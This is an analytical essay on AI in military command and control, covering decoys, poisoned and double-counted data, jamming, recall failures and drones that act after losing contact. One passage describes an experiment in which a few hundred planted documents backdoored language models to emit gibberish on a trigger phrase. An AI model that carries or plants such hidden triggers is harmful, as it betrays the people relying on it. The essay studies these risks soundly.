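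Data about buildings also go out of date, as the record of the school site in Minab reportedly did.

### How false data mislead a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts images, sounds or radar signals into categories. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it learns which features tend to go with each label. It may learn, for example, that a long box on a lorry usually means a rocket launcher. This works well until an enemy builds a decoy with the same features or hides those features on a real launcher.

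A decoy imitates the features that people or software use to identify a real target. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drone operators spotted them and passed on their positions. Decoys therefore fooled people well before AI did much of the searching, but a classifier can repeat the mistake much faster. Suppose an enemy has 10 real launchers and 30 decoys. If the software recognises 90 percent of the real launchers and mistakes 40 percent of the decoys for real ones, it reports 9 launchers and 12 decoys, so more than half its reports are wrong.

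Decoys also use up the time of the people who check targets. In the earlier queue model, if decoys add two requests an hour to an officer's usual 12, the average time to a decision triples.

Hiding the expected features works too. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a detector to recognise Marines walking, then asked eight Marines to approach it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box. A human guard would have noticed the moving box, but the training data contained nothing like it. A current detector would probably do much better, but its designers would still have to anticipate what an enemy might try.

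A spoofed position can mislead software that is working correctly. In June 2021, public ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships still in port at Odesa. A program that used only the tracking data could have reported a dangerous approach that never happened.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while engineers are training a model. An enemy who can slip false or wrongly labelled examples into the training set may teach the model a mistake that appears only under certain conditions. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with language models of four sizes. About 250 planted documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on about 20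 times as much data as the smallest. The result suggests that a huge training set may not dilute the effect of a few bad examples. It doesn't show that an enemy could get such examples into a military system's training data, or that they would cause errors more harmful than gibberish.

### One error that looks like three sources

Commanders guard against false reports by looking for a second source. Data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture, can automate that check. But the check can fail without anyone noticing if the reports are not independent.

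Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a building is an enemy headquarters, or odds of 1 to 9. Each source is four times as likely to report a headquarters when one is there as when one isn't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The new odds are 64 to 9, a probability of about 88 percent.

Now suppose that an old report was in the database, an analyst who had read it labelled the building a headquarters in a new photograph, and a program summarised both. The screen shows three items that agree, but they all depend on the old report and should count as one piece of evidence. The odds should then be 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent, which might well be too low for a commander who would strike at 88 percent.

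Engineers call this double counting or "data incest". They can reduce it by recording where each report came from and counting reports with a common origin only once. They can also use cautious formulas that assume reports overlap, but these give too little weight to independent sources.

Even before AI, repetition could make a few intelligence sources look like many. The US commission on pre-war intelligence about Iraq's weapons found in 2005 that the president's daily briefings had this effect. Software can spread such an error to every headquarters in seconds.

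Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that armies using similar AI models may share the same blind spots. If two headquarters use the same model and both identify a decoy as a launcher, the second identification does not independently confirm the first. The article includes no tests on military systems, but its reasoning is sound and supports keeping at least one analyst or program that works from the original data.

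### What the enemy intends

Even perfect data on an enemy's forces may not reveal what its commander intends. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian forces massing along the Suez Canal and judged that this was probably another exercise. Egypt then attacked. A program trained on Egypt's earlier exercises would probably have made the same error.

AI can still help by noticing details that people overlook, such as field hospitals or unusual ammunition deliveries. But there have been few major surprise attacks for a model to learn from, and an enemy who knows which signs the model uses can fake or hide them. The enemy commander may also not have decided what to do yet, so there would be no intention to detect. That decision may depend on what one's own side does next.

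### Cheaper predictions, more valuable judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI may make people more important in war. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using known data to estimate something unknown, such as what is under a camouflage net. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and so increases the value of good data and clear judgement.

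Suppose software gives a 70 percent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 30 percent chance that it is a civilian lorry. Let B be the value of destroying a launcher and H the harm of hitting a lorry. A commander who weighs only these two outcomes should strike if:

0.7 × B > 0.3 × H

The commander should therefore strike only if hitting the lorry would be less than about 2.3 times as bad as destroying the launcher would be good. With a 90 percent prediction, the limit rises to 9 times. Better software changes the limit, but someone still has to decide how bad it would be to kill the lorry's driver. If the software examines a thousand vehicles a day instead of ten, people will have to make that judgment far more often.

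In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) accept that machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and good data are plentiful. Predicting when a lorry engine will fail meets those conditions much better than predicting how an enemy government will respond to an attack.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected that armies using AI would become more complex, and that data and judgement would become attractive targets for an enemy. Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) quotes their forecast of "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy" instead of rapid robotic wars. Several events of 2026 fit that forecast, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the outdated record in Minab. The Scarlet Dragon exercises suggest the opposite, since Maven let a small team do the work of a much larger one. However, the engineers behind the software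 are part of the complexity Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind.

Software now ranks targets and proposes courses of action, so it arguably performs some of the judgement too. Its rankings contain value judgements even if nobody states them, because someone decided how much weight the software should give to speed, ammunition and civilian harm. Commanders who don't know those weights may be applying another person's judgement without realising it.

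### Johnson's criticism of a faster OODA loop

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, uses Boyd's theory to criticise attempts to automate the loop. He argues that speed matters less than orientation, which he takes to include understanding the wider political situation. A program can optimise the goal it was given, but the goal that makes sense may change during a war. If a government decides it wants a ceasefire, a headquarters that finds targets faster may be working against that aim.

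Johnson also argues that armies can't keep the effects of AI at the tactical level, because a small strike can have large political consequences. He doesn't think the line between machine prediction and human judgement will stay clear either, since software selects what people see. Tools meant to reduce the fog of war may therefore add friction, especially if allies or departments already disagree about the aims of a war.

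He describes two opposite dangers for command. The first is that AI may ask too much of "strategic corporals", the Marine general Charles Krulak's term for junior leaders whose decisions have strategic effects. They would have to judge the AI's reliability as well as fight. The second is "tactical generals", senior officers who use detailed live information to direct small units from far away, which gives their juniors less practice at making decisions. An army could suffer from both, with generals interfering while the link works and unprepared juniors taking over when jamming cuts it.

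Johnson goes too far in claiming that AI can't reliably help people understand a strategic situation. He supports this mainly with theory and analogies to chaos and complexity, not with tests of military software. He was also writing about narrow programs, which he calls static and predefined, whereas current language models can deal with unfamiliar questions and revise a plan when told that the aim has changed. His warning about sparse and manipulated data has held up better, because an enemy can feed misleading data to a more capable model too.

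### What machines already see

Human staffs have a poor record of dealing with the fog of war, and any fair comparison with AI has to include it. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, a career intelligence officer who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled briefing commanders with charts his staff had made the day before. The charts did not show what the enemy was doing on the day of the briefing, and small units went into dangerous places without current intelligence. Breaking Defense, reporting his remarks, compares AI to a flashlight in a fight between two men in the dark.

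The evidence for using machines has become much stronger since then. In the Air Force experiments of 2025 and 2026 described earlier, the best software planned much faster than people and made fewer mistakes. US forces have since relied on Maven throughout the campaign in Iran. Machines can search and combine more data than people, and refusing to use them would leave useful information unread.

Combining sensors can also expose deception. Suppose a decoy has an even chance of fooling each of three sensors. If their errors are independent, it fools all three only one time in eight. The same arithmetic gave a false 88 percent in the headquarters example because independence was wrongly assumed, but it holds here because the sensors work in different ways. An army therefore gains more from adding a different kind of sensor than from adding another copy of one it already has.

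The published results show that AI can outperform a staff at processing information, but not by how much when an enemy is shaping that information. No enemy was trying to corrupt the Air Force's briefing, and the Pentagon's account of the Iran campaign did not say how many of the targets were decoys. The flashlight comparison has a similar limit, because a flashlight also makes the person holding it easier to see.

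### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002, the best-known test of a networked force against an opponent who avoided the network, took place before modern AI. The $250 million American exercise had about 13,500 participants and combined live forces with computer simulations. It was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. Blue, the American side, tested ideas much like Owens's, including a large database that represented the enemy as a set of connected systems. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red.

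Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains how Red avoided having its communications intercepted by Blue. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers used flashing lights to clear aircraft for take-off. Commanders who had known each other for years received broad orders and worked out the details themselves, which Van Riper called being "in command and out of control". Red still sent some urgent or routine messages electronically.

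Red then struck first, with missiles from land, sea and air. It defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Accounts of the exercise usually put the losses at 16 ships. The controllers counted only four as destroyed. Van Riper said they needed that result to let Blue continue.

Blue failed partly because its side misinterpreted information it already had. Blue's intelligence summary had noted that Red was training to hit an important American ship with several kinds of weapon almost simultaneously. On 26 July Red rehearsed its strike with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and saw no reaction. Blue's database also described Red's unusual way of communicating, but the staff who simulated attacks on Red's communications assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite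 phones, which Blue could intercept. In each case Blue's side expected the enemy to behave as it would have itself.

Blue may also have helped provoke the attack. It had sent Red a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July, and a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf early that morning. Van Riper thought the deadline marked the start of an invasion and concluded he had to strike first. A program that predicted Red's behaviour without accounting for Blue's threats would have missed one of the main causes of the attack.

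General William Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, disputed the lessons in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but blamed the simulation for much of the damage. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, so the computer placed their simulated versions close to Red's shore instead of over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic. These objections are serious, and they make the number of ships sunk weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

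Van Riper wrote that from 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and gave orders directly to Red's forces. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and attack them, and later the controllers scripted a surrender on two islands. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the results in advance. He said that an experiment had to test certain ideas in a limited time, and that some transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Those constraints may justify restarting the exercise, but they also mean that Blue's later success can't show that its ideas would work against an enemy free to resist.

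Blue's failure to find Red's commander in the simulation is better evidence for Van Riper's method, because it didn't depend on where the ships were. Blue started looking for him on 1 August. On 5 August the controllers began scripting his location each day, and Blue killed him on 9 August, as planned. The same methods might not hide him as well in 2026, because drones, satellites and image-recognition software would have a better chance of spotting him or his couriers.

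Couriers also slowed Red's orders. Red could accept the delay because it had planned its first strike in advance and chosen when to launch it, but reacting to Blue's next move would have been harder. A courier travelling at 60 km/h needs two hours to reach a unit 120 km away. If the commander changes the order an hour after the courier leaves, a second courier travelling at the same speed will arrive an hour after the unit has received the old order.

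## When links fail during fast operations

A jammed radio can make an order late in the same way as a slow courier, and a fast enemy leaves less time to spare for the delay. Both pressures fit into one condition. A commander can affect an action only if:

R + U + D + O < W

R is the time a report takes to reach the commander, U the time the commander needs to understand it, D the time to decide, and O the time the order takes to reach the force. W is the decision window, measured here from when the force on the spot learns that a decision is needed, because the commander may not find out until later.

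Jamming lengthens R and O. It often lengthens U as well, since a commander who receives half a report has to ask for the rest. A faster enemy shortens W. AI can shorten U and D, but it can't analyse a report that has not arrived.

Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) leaves out communication between people. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, notes that this omission hardly matters for one person but limits a commander who works through others. He divides a fighting force into sensors, communicators, processors, deciders and effectors (whatever carries out the decision), and an enemy can attack any of them. A tank holds all five inside its armour, so its commander can spot a target and fire without using a radio. A headquarters directing a distant drone needs a working link twice in every cycle, first to receive the drone's sensor data and then to send it orders.

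### A 90-second window

Suppose a patrol boat is guarding a tanker when a speedboat turns towards them. Its driver may be an attacker or a careless fisherman. The crew can't fire without permission from a headquarters ashore, and in 90 seconds the speedboat will be too close to stop. All the timings are illustrative.

| Step | Good link | Link fails for 60 seconds as the crew calls |
|---|---|---|
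| Report reaches headquarters (R) | 5 s | 65 s |
| Commander understands it (U) | 20 s | 20 s |
| Commander decides (D) | 25 s | 25 s |
| Order reaches the boat (O) | 5 s | 5 s |
| **Total** | **55 s** | **115 s** |
| Result | 35 s to spare | 25 s late |

The same interruption does less harm if it begins ten seconds after the crew calls, because the report has already arrived and the commander can consider it while the link is down. The commander decides at 50 seconds and waits 20 seconds for the link to return. The decision reaches the boat at 75 seconds, which is in time.

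A link's average reliability is a poor guide to whether it will work in an attack. If the link fails for one minute in every ten, regardless of what the speedboat is doing, the order will be late about one time in ten, but an enemy who starts jamming as the speedboat turns can delay the order every time.

Speed alone can have the same effect. If the speedboat goes twice as fast, the window shrinks to 45 seconds and the order arrives 10 seconds late, even over a perfect link.

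### Four cases

Whether events count as fast depends on the link. When the link is good, events are fast if the window is hardly longer than the normal exchange of report and order. When the link is lost, they are fast if the window will close before contact returns and an order gets through. In the example, a 90-second window leaves enough time for an order despite a 20-second dropout, but not if the link is down for a minute at the wrong moment.

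| Link | Events | What the commander can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Slow | Ask questions, check another source, change or cancel the order | Choosing which bridge to attack tomorrow |
| Good | Fast | Approve or refuse a prepared option, or stop an action already under way | Approving a shot at an incoming missile |
| Lost | Slow | Repair the link, try another channel, send a courier, or wait | Moving a brigade overnight |
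| Lost | Fast | Nothing until contact returns | The speedboat during a minute of jamming |

When the link is good and events are slow, the commander has real control, and the main danger is interfering too much. If events speed up, the commander can still choose but has little time to check, especially if other requests are waiting. When the link is lost and events are slow, the plan may go out of date, but the commander can usually correct it before it does damage.

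When a force loses its link during fast events, nothing the commander learns or decides during them can reach it in time. The force must rely on what it already has, such as its orders, its training, its own view of the scene, and any rules engineers have built into its weapons. If the patrol boat's crew already have authority to fire, they can use it. Otherwise they must hold fire or disobey. Holding fire also follows from an earlier choice, because whoever wrote the rule decided what the crew should do if they heard nothing.

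Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, proposes switching between arrangements for human authority as tempo and the risk of escalation change. A person might approve each action when the risk of escalation is high, but only supervise when events move fast. This is sensible while the link works, but changing the arrangement requires an order. Either that order must arrive before the link fails, or the force needs a rule that makes the change automatically.

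An automatic rule gives the enemy some influence over which arrangement applies, because the enemy can jam the link. If the crew may fire when the link is down, the enemy can then send a fishing boat towards them to draw their fire, and if they may not, it can attack. A rule that also depends on what the crew can see, such as weapons on the speedboat's deck, is harder to exploit.

### AI on distant servers

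AI can lose its speed advantage when the network fails. In the second DASH experiment, software took about 8 seconds to write options that took people about 16 minutes. If the same software ran on a distant server and the link failed for 20 minutes, its options would arrive about four minutes after a staff working by hand had finished.

That comparison assumes the headquarters still has a staff that can work by hand. A team of 20 that relies on software to do the work of 2,000 people can't do that work by hand during an outage. The servers are also targets, as Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf showed.

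The obvious remedy is to run AI close to the people who use it. In *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, Shanahan (2024), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who worked on Project Maven, imagines how this might turn out by 2035. In one future, even the smallest field devices can generate and compare courses of action, using software designed for poor connections. In another, intense electronic warfare worsens the failures of AI-enabled command systems, and few backups are available. Front-line units and headquarters also get contradictory guidance because their models rely on different data.

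These scenarios are invented, not tested, but the contradiction is a likely result of working offline. A model on a tablet can keep calculating after the link fails, but it no longer receives other units' reports. If ten units lose contact for an hour, each may end up with a different picture of the battle, and its model will recommend actions based on that picture. Local AI therefore does more to preserve decision speed than coordination.

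### Attacking the links first

A force that depends heavily on its links gives an enemy a good reason to attack them. Suppose two forces fight equally well when connected, but without links one keeps 80 percent of its effectiveness and the other only 20 percent. An enemy gains four times as much by cutting the second force's links.

Chinese military writers have built much of their theory of victory on this kind of reasoning. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a study for the American think tank RAND, Engstrom (2018) traces their thinking to the wars of 1991 in Iraq and 1999 in Kosovo, which US-led coalitions won without having to annihilate the opposing army. The Chinese writers concluded that modern war is a contest between whole systems of sensors, headquarters, weapons and support. In "system destruction warfare", a force wins by paralysing the enemy's system so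 that the enemy loses the will and ability to resist.

Engstrom found four kinds of target in these writings, in rough order of importance:

- The flow of information, especially key data links and network sites. Parts of the force that lose it become "information isolated".
- Essential functions, which probably include command, reconnaissance and firepower.
- The physical structure behind those functions, such as the nodes of a command network. Attacking it could take a large number of successful precision strikes.
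- The timing and tempo of the enemy's cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation.

Attacks on information flow lengthen R and O directly. Attacks on timing are subtler, and one suggestion is to destroy a weapon just before it receives its orders, so that the enemy has to notice the loss, find another weapon and start the cycle again. If the patrol boat's gun failed just as permission arrived, bringing in another boat would take a second full cycle, ending at 110 seconds, 20 seconds too late, even though the link had worked throughout.

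Much of this was aspiration when Engstrom wrote, and PLA writers were still debating it. The PLA had not finished mechanising its forces, let alone linking them. Wuthnow's *PLA Systems Attack*, a later set of slides from the US National Defense University, still lists system destruction among the PLA's core concepts, but adds the condition that one's own system has to keep functioning. By seeking "seamlessly linked" networks for its own forces, the PLA is creating a similar weakness for an opponent to attack.

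Russian doctrine has a comparable aim, which Russian officers call "disorganisation". *Connecting GPS Interference with Russia's A2AD Concept* (Thomas, 2019) applies the term to disrupting command and control electronically, including by GPS jamming. According to MITRE's *Russia's Electronic Warfare Force*, Russian electronic-warfare brigades were each developing a disorganisation plan. *Electronic Warfare in Contemporary Russian Military Thought* (McDermott, 2022) quotes an official definition that covers changing the quality of the enemy's information as well as the speed at which it moves. False or damaged information lengthens U in the timing condition, because a commander has to work out which reports to believe.

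The doctrine was a poor guide to what Russia did in February 2022. McDermott found the lack of advanced electronic warfare in the first phase of the invasion of Ukraine "especially mystifying", and ADBR's *The Russian Army's use of electronic warfare* called Russia's use of it underwhelming. Russian jamming later became a serious problem for Ukrainian drones, so the early failure may have been due more to planning than to equipment.

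A force that reorganises around better networks could become more vulnerable when they fail. McGiffin argues that better networks will make intermediate headquarters "extraneous and cumbersome" and may reduce the need for mission command. But he also credits mission command with making a force less reliant on communications. Removing intermediate headquarters would shorten R and O while the network works, but if it failed, fewer people nearby would have the authority to make decisions.

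### When an order to stop does not arrive

Jamming can prolong fighting that both governments want to end, even if no soldier disobeys, because a force that doesn't receive an order to stop will keep attacking. If jamming blocks an order to attack, the force usually stays where it was.

The problem is much older than radio. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814, but the news had not crossed the Atlantic when British troops attacked New Orleans on 8 January. The British suffered about 2,000 casualties. The war was not formally over, because the United States had not yet ratified the treaty, but earlier news of the signing might have prevented the battle.

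Recalling many units is harder than recalling one. Suppose a headquarters can try three times to send each unit a recall order before an attack, and each try has an independent 40 percent chance of success. A single unit will get the order 78 percent of the time, but ten units will all get it only about 9 percent of the time. An attack by one unit that missed the order may be enough to break a ceasefire.

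The headquarters also has to know whether the recall worked. A unit's acknowledgement travels back over the same poor link, so silence could mean that the order never arrived or that only the reply was lost. A unit also can't obey every message telling it to stop, because an enemy could send a false one. Codes that prove an order is genuine protect against this, but they can also cause a genuine order to fail if the unit's keys are damaged or out of date.

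Leaders can avoid some of these problems by giving an attack order an expiry time, so that units stop unless they receive a renewal. But an enemy who jams the renewal can then stop an attack that the leaders still want.

An Iranian case from March 2026 may show what happens when leaders try to restrain forces that already have authority to act. The Jerusalem Post reported that on 1 March a drone hit foreign workers' housing at Oman's port of Duqm, injuring one person, and that debris from another fell near fuel tanks. Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the attack was "not our choice". According to Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), he explained that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. He also said Iran had already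 told its forces to be careful about their targets.

The Washington Examiner's *Iranian drones strike Oman oil depot despite countries' friendly relations* connects this to "Mosaic Defense", an Iranian strategy that lets local commanders order strikes so they can keep fighting if an enemy kills their leaders. The isolation was therefore at least partly deliberate, with no sign that jamming caused it. A minister also has an obvious motive to blame distant units for an attack on a friendly mediator. Two days later, Iran's General Staff denied that its forces had struck Oman, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict* (2026).

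The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) gives Araghchi's account some support. Iran's attacks on 1 March were inconsistent, and the report took this as a sign that units might be struggling to coordinate large attacks. But American and Israeli strikes had also reduced Iran's ability to retaliate, which could explain part of the inconsistency.

Recall can work under difficult conditions too. In autumn 1962 the Soviet navy sent the submarine B-75, with two nuclear torpedoes, to protect ships bound for Cuba, and recalled it once the United States announced a blockade. Another submarine, B-88, sailed to Pearl Harbor with orders to attack the base if war broke out. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), B-88 received an order to return on 14 November, but Moscow rescinded it the same day.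 The submarine did not get home until late December. If it had received only the first order, it would have left while Moscow wanted it to stay.

### Submarine B-59

The best-known example of lost contact under pressure comes from the same crisis. On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola peninsula for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy hunted them without knowing about the torpedoes. On 24 October it issued a notice that its ships would signal submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges. The State Department passed the notice to Moscow, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

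Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard B-59, which Valentin Savitsky captained. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov recalled that the submarines had unreliable contact with headquarters and followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio. Temperatures aboard reached 50°C or more, and many sailors fainted. On 27 October American destroyers tracked B-59 and dropped practice charges. The submarine surfaced that evening because its batteries were exhausted. American deck logs support this part of the story.

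Witnesses disagree about what Savitsky did with the nuclear torpedo. Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team aboard, gives one version in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different one in an interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarises.

| Disputed detail | Orlov | Ketov |
|---|---|---|
| When the danger came | Underwater, before B-59 surfaced | After it surfaced, on the conning tower |
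| What caused it | Hours of explosions, and no contact with the General Staff | American actions that Savitsky took for an attack |
| How far the order went | Savitsky told the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it | The order never reached that officer |
| What ended it | Savitsky regained control of himself and consulted Arkhipov and the political officer | Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, and called Savitsky back |

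Ketov was not aboard B-59, and Orlov was not on the conning tower. Arkhipov's talk supports Ketov's account of where the incident happened. Arkhipov described aircraft flying just above the tower, blinding searchlights, and cannon fire past the submarine. But he did not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, or any part he played in stopping one. Two other crew members later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but according to Burr and Blanton, the other captains did not believe he would have. The evidence therefore does not firmly establish the popular story that Arkhipov alone prevented a nuclear war.

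Savitsky's authority is also unclear. Arkhipov quoted written instructions that allowed the use of conventional weapons on the navy commander's order or in response to an armed attack. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the captains also had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Yet on B-130, another of the four submarines, the officer responsible for the torpedo warned his captain that arming it required permission from headquarters. If both accounts are right, Moscow had sent nuclear weapons out of reliable contact without making the rules clear to everyone aboard.

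B-59 had lost its communications link, but Savitsky had more time than it first appears. The Americans were not trying to sink the submarine, and he did not have to choose within seconds between firing and dying. He could surface, look around and signal, as he eventually did. He may have thought he had to act immediately, a mistake that was easier to make without the notice that the charges were harmless.

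Brief delays may have helped Savitsky. In Ketov's version, a signalman and his equipment blocked the ladder as Savitsky tried to go below. In Arkhipov's, the searchlights kept him from giving any order until he could see that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov thought that if Savitsky had instinctively dived after the first burst, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. A faster response would have given the crew less chance to discover their mistake.

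### Which missions leave no time

Jamming doesn't put most commanders in this position. It is often intermittent and usually local, because power and line of sight limit a jammer's reach. The Starshield dropouts reported by a Ukrainian corps lasted 10 to 20 seconds. A single 20-second dropout would leave the patrol boat's order 15 seconds to spare, though two would make it 5 seconds late. Starlink's failure in July 2025 lasted two and a half hours, which was much worse for pilots already in flight, but a headquarters planning the next day's movements could wait that long.

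Jamming can also interfere with the attacker's own radios and drones. An attacker who can't coordinate may have to advance more slowly, which gives the defender more time. But a force can plan an attack in advance and launch it without much communication, as Van Riper did in his opening strike in Millennium Challenge, and a missile already in flight may need no communication at all.

Many military decisions allow hours or days. A brigade can keep moving towards a bridge while its staff repairs a radio. A building will still be there when contact returns, so a lost link is a good reason to postpone an attack on it. In such cases, a commander who claims there was no time to ask may have started too late.

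A mission counts as lost-and-fast only if the time to act runs out before contact returns and nobody on the spot has the authority to act. Missile defence often meets the first condition but not the second, because a ship's captain or battery commander is close to the radar and can hold authority to fire. It meets both only if permission must come from a distant headquarters or if jamming cuts the crew off from its own launchers.

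Remotely steered interceptors meet both tests more often, since one dropout can last longer than the time the pilot has to act. A submarine or aircraft also meets them if it comes under real attack while out of contact and its rules require permission to fire back.

Calling off a strike at the last moment also requires a working link. In the earlier jamming example, a drone with a spread-spectrum radio lost reliable contact 6 km from the enemy jammer. If its target is beside the jammer and it flies at 120 km/h, the last 6 km take three minutes. A bus could stop next to the target in that time, and even if a lookout reported it at once, the crew might have no way to tell the drone to turn away.

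## Weapons that keep operating after contact is lost

The crew or manufacturer decided before launch what the drone would do in those last three minutes. When its receiver has picked up no signal for a set time, often a few seconds, an uncrewed system can return, wait, attack a target that a person has already chosen, or look for a target itself.

| Setting | What the drone does | Who selects the target | Main drawback |
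|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back towards its launch point | Nobody, because it does not attack | It has to know where it is, and it may lead the enemy to its crew. |
| Wait | Hovers or circles until contact returns | A person, once the link is back | It uses up its battery and is easy to shoot down. |
| Continue | Attacks the target already chosen | A person, before the link failed | Nobody can call it off. |
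| Search | Looks for anything that fits a description and attacks it | The machine | It may attack something no person would have chosen. |

Crews can combine these settings, for example by having a surveillance drone circle for a while and then go home. If the drone is ten minutes from home with 25 minutes of battery left, it can circle for at most 15 minutes. That is long enough to outlast a 20-second dropout, but not an outage as long as Starlink's in July 2025.

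Returning and waiting are the cautious settings, but they let an enemy stop an attack by jamming alone. An army that expects heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to want weapons that continue or search.

### Who selects the target

The current public text of the Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A drone that continues toward its target after losing contact may steer itself and time its own explosion, but a person selected the vehicle it hits. In that respect it resembles an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either. With a drone that searches for a target, a person supplies only a description and an area, and the software identifies which vehicle there fits the description.

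Weapons of both kinds already exist. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gave the American Switchblade 600 as an example of a weapon that can keep pursuing a selected target after it loses its link. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Finding a military radar is easier than finding a lorry, because the radar emits a distinctive signal.

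The line between continuing and searching is less clear when the operator selects a group. The directive allows operators to select a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as all tanks of one model. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, each could be up to 10 km away, within an area of about 314 square kilometres. Software searching an area that large can't identify which tanks belonged to the original formation, so in practice it would be attacking a class. With a working link, the swarm could at least request a decision from an operator.

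A person must also have chosen the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon's definition should cover headquarters software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as software inside a drone. If such a program picked the target and nobody reviewed the choice, a drone that merely continued to the target would be the last part of an autonomous system. This seems right, since the computer's location makes no difference to the people at the target.

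Some drones need an operator's approval to attack only because a rule requires it. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves and could probably carry out a whole attack, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator had to approve each attack. Under that rule, a drone that loses its link before approval can't attack. An army under pressure could change the rule much faster than it could build a new drone.

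### How a drone follows a target by camera

Most of the AI guidance in Ukraine helps a drone continue, and it works roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio, watching its video.
2. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software stores its image.
3. The software looks for that image in each new video frame and steers to keep it centred.
4. As the vehicle grows larger and the angle changes, the software updates the stored image.
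5. If the link fails during the dive, the drone keeps following the vehicle until it hits.

The software has to update its stored image because a vehicle looks ten times wider at 100 metres than at a kilometre. But each update can include a little of the background, and these errors can add up until the software is following the background instead of the vehicle. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This kind of error could explain the swerve, but so could smoke or a glitch in the controls.

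CSIS reported in its 2025 study of Ukraine that the usual distance at which drones lock on to a target had risen from 300 metres to about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. At 120 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 9 seconds, 1 km in 30 seconds and 2 km in a minute. Locking on from farther away therefore protects more of the attack from jamming, but it can also lengthen the time in which nobody can call the attack off.

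A 1 km lock is enough against short-range jammers, which break the link only over the last few hundred metres. It is much less help against a jammer that breaks the link 6 km out, as in the earlier example, because the drone would then have to fly 5 km, or two and a half minutes, before it could lock on. Software can guide the drone across that gap by comparing the ground below with a stored map, but the drone then has to find the target again.

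After about two and a half minutes, a parked launcher will probably still be in the same place, but a lorry moving at 40 km/h could be 1.7 km away, with a different lorry where it had been. The Pentagon's directive counts some weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that their users follow procedures to maximise the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. This is easier to ensure for a warship in open water than for a lorry on a busy road.

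### From 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80

The best-known figures on how well this guidance works come from the same CSIS study, which drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reported that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch, raised the rate of successful engagements from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is correct only if the starting rate was about 20 percent; from 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

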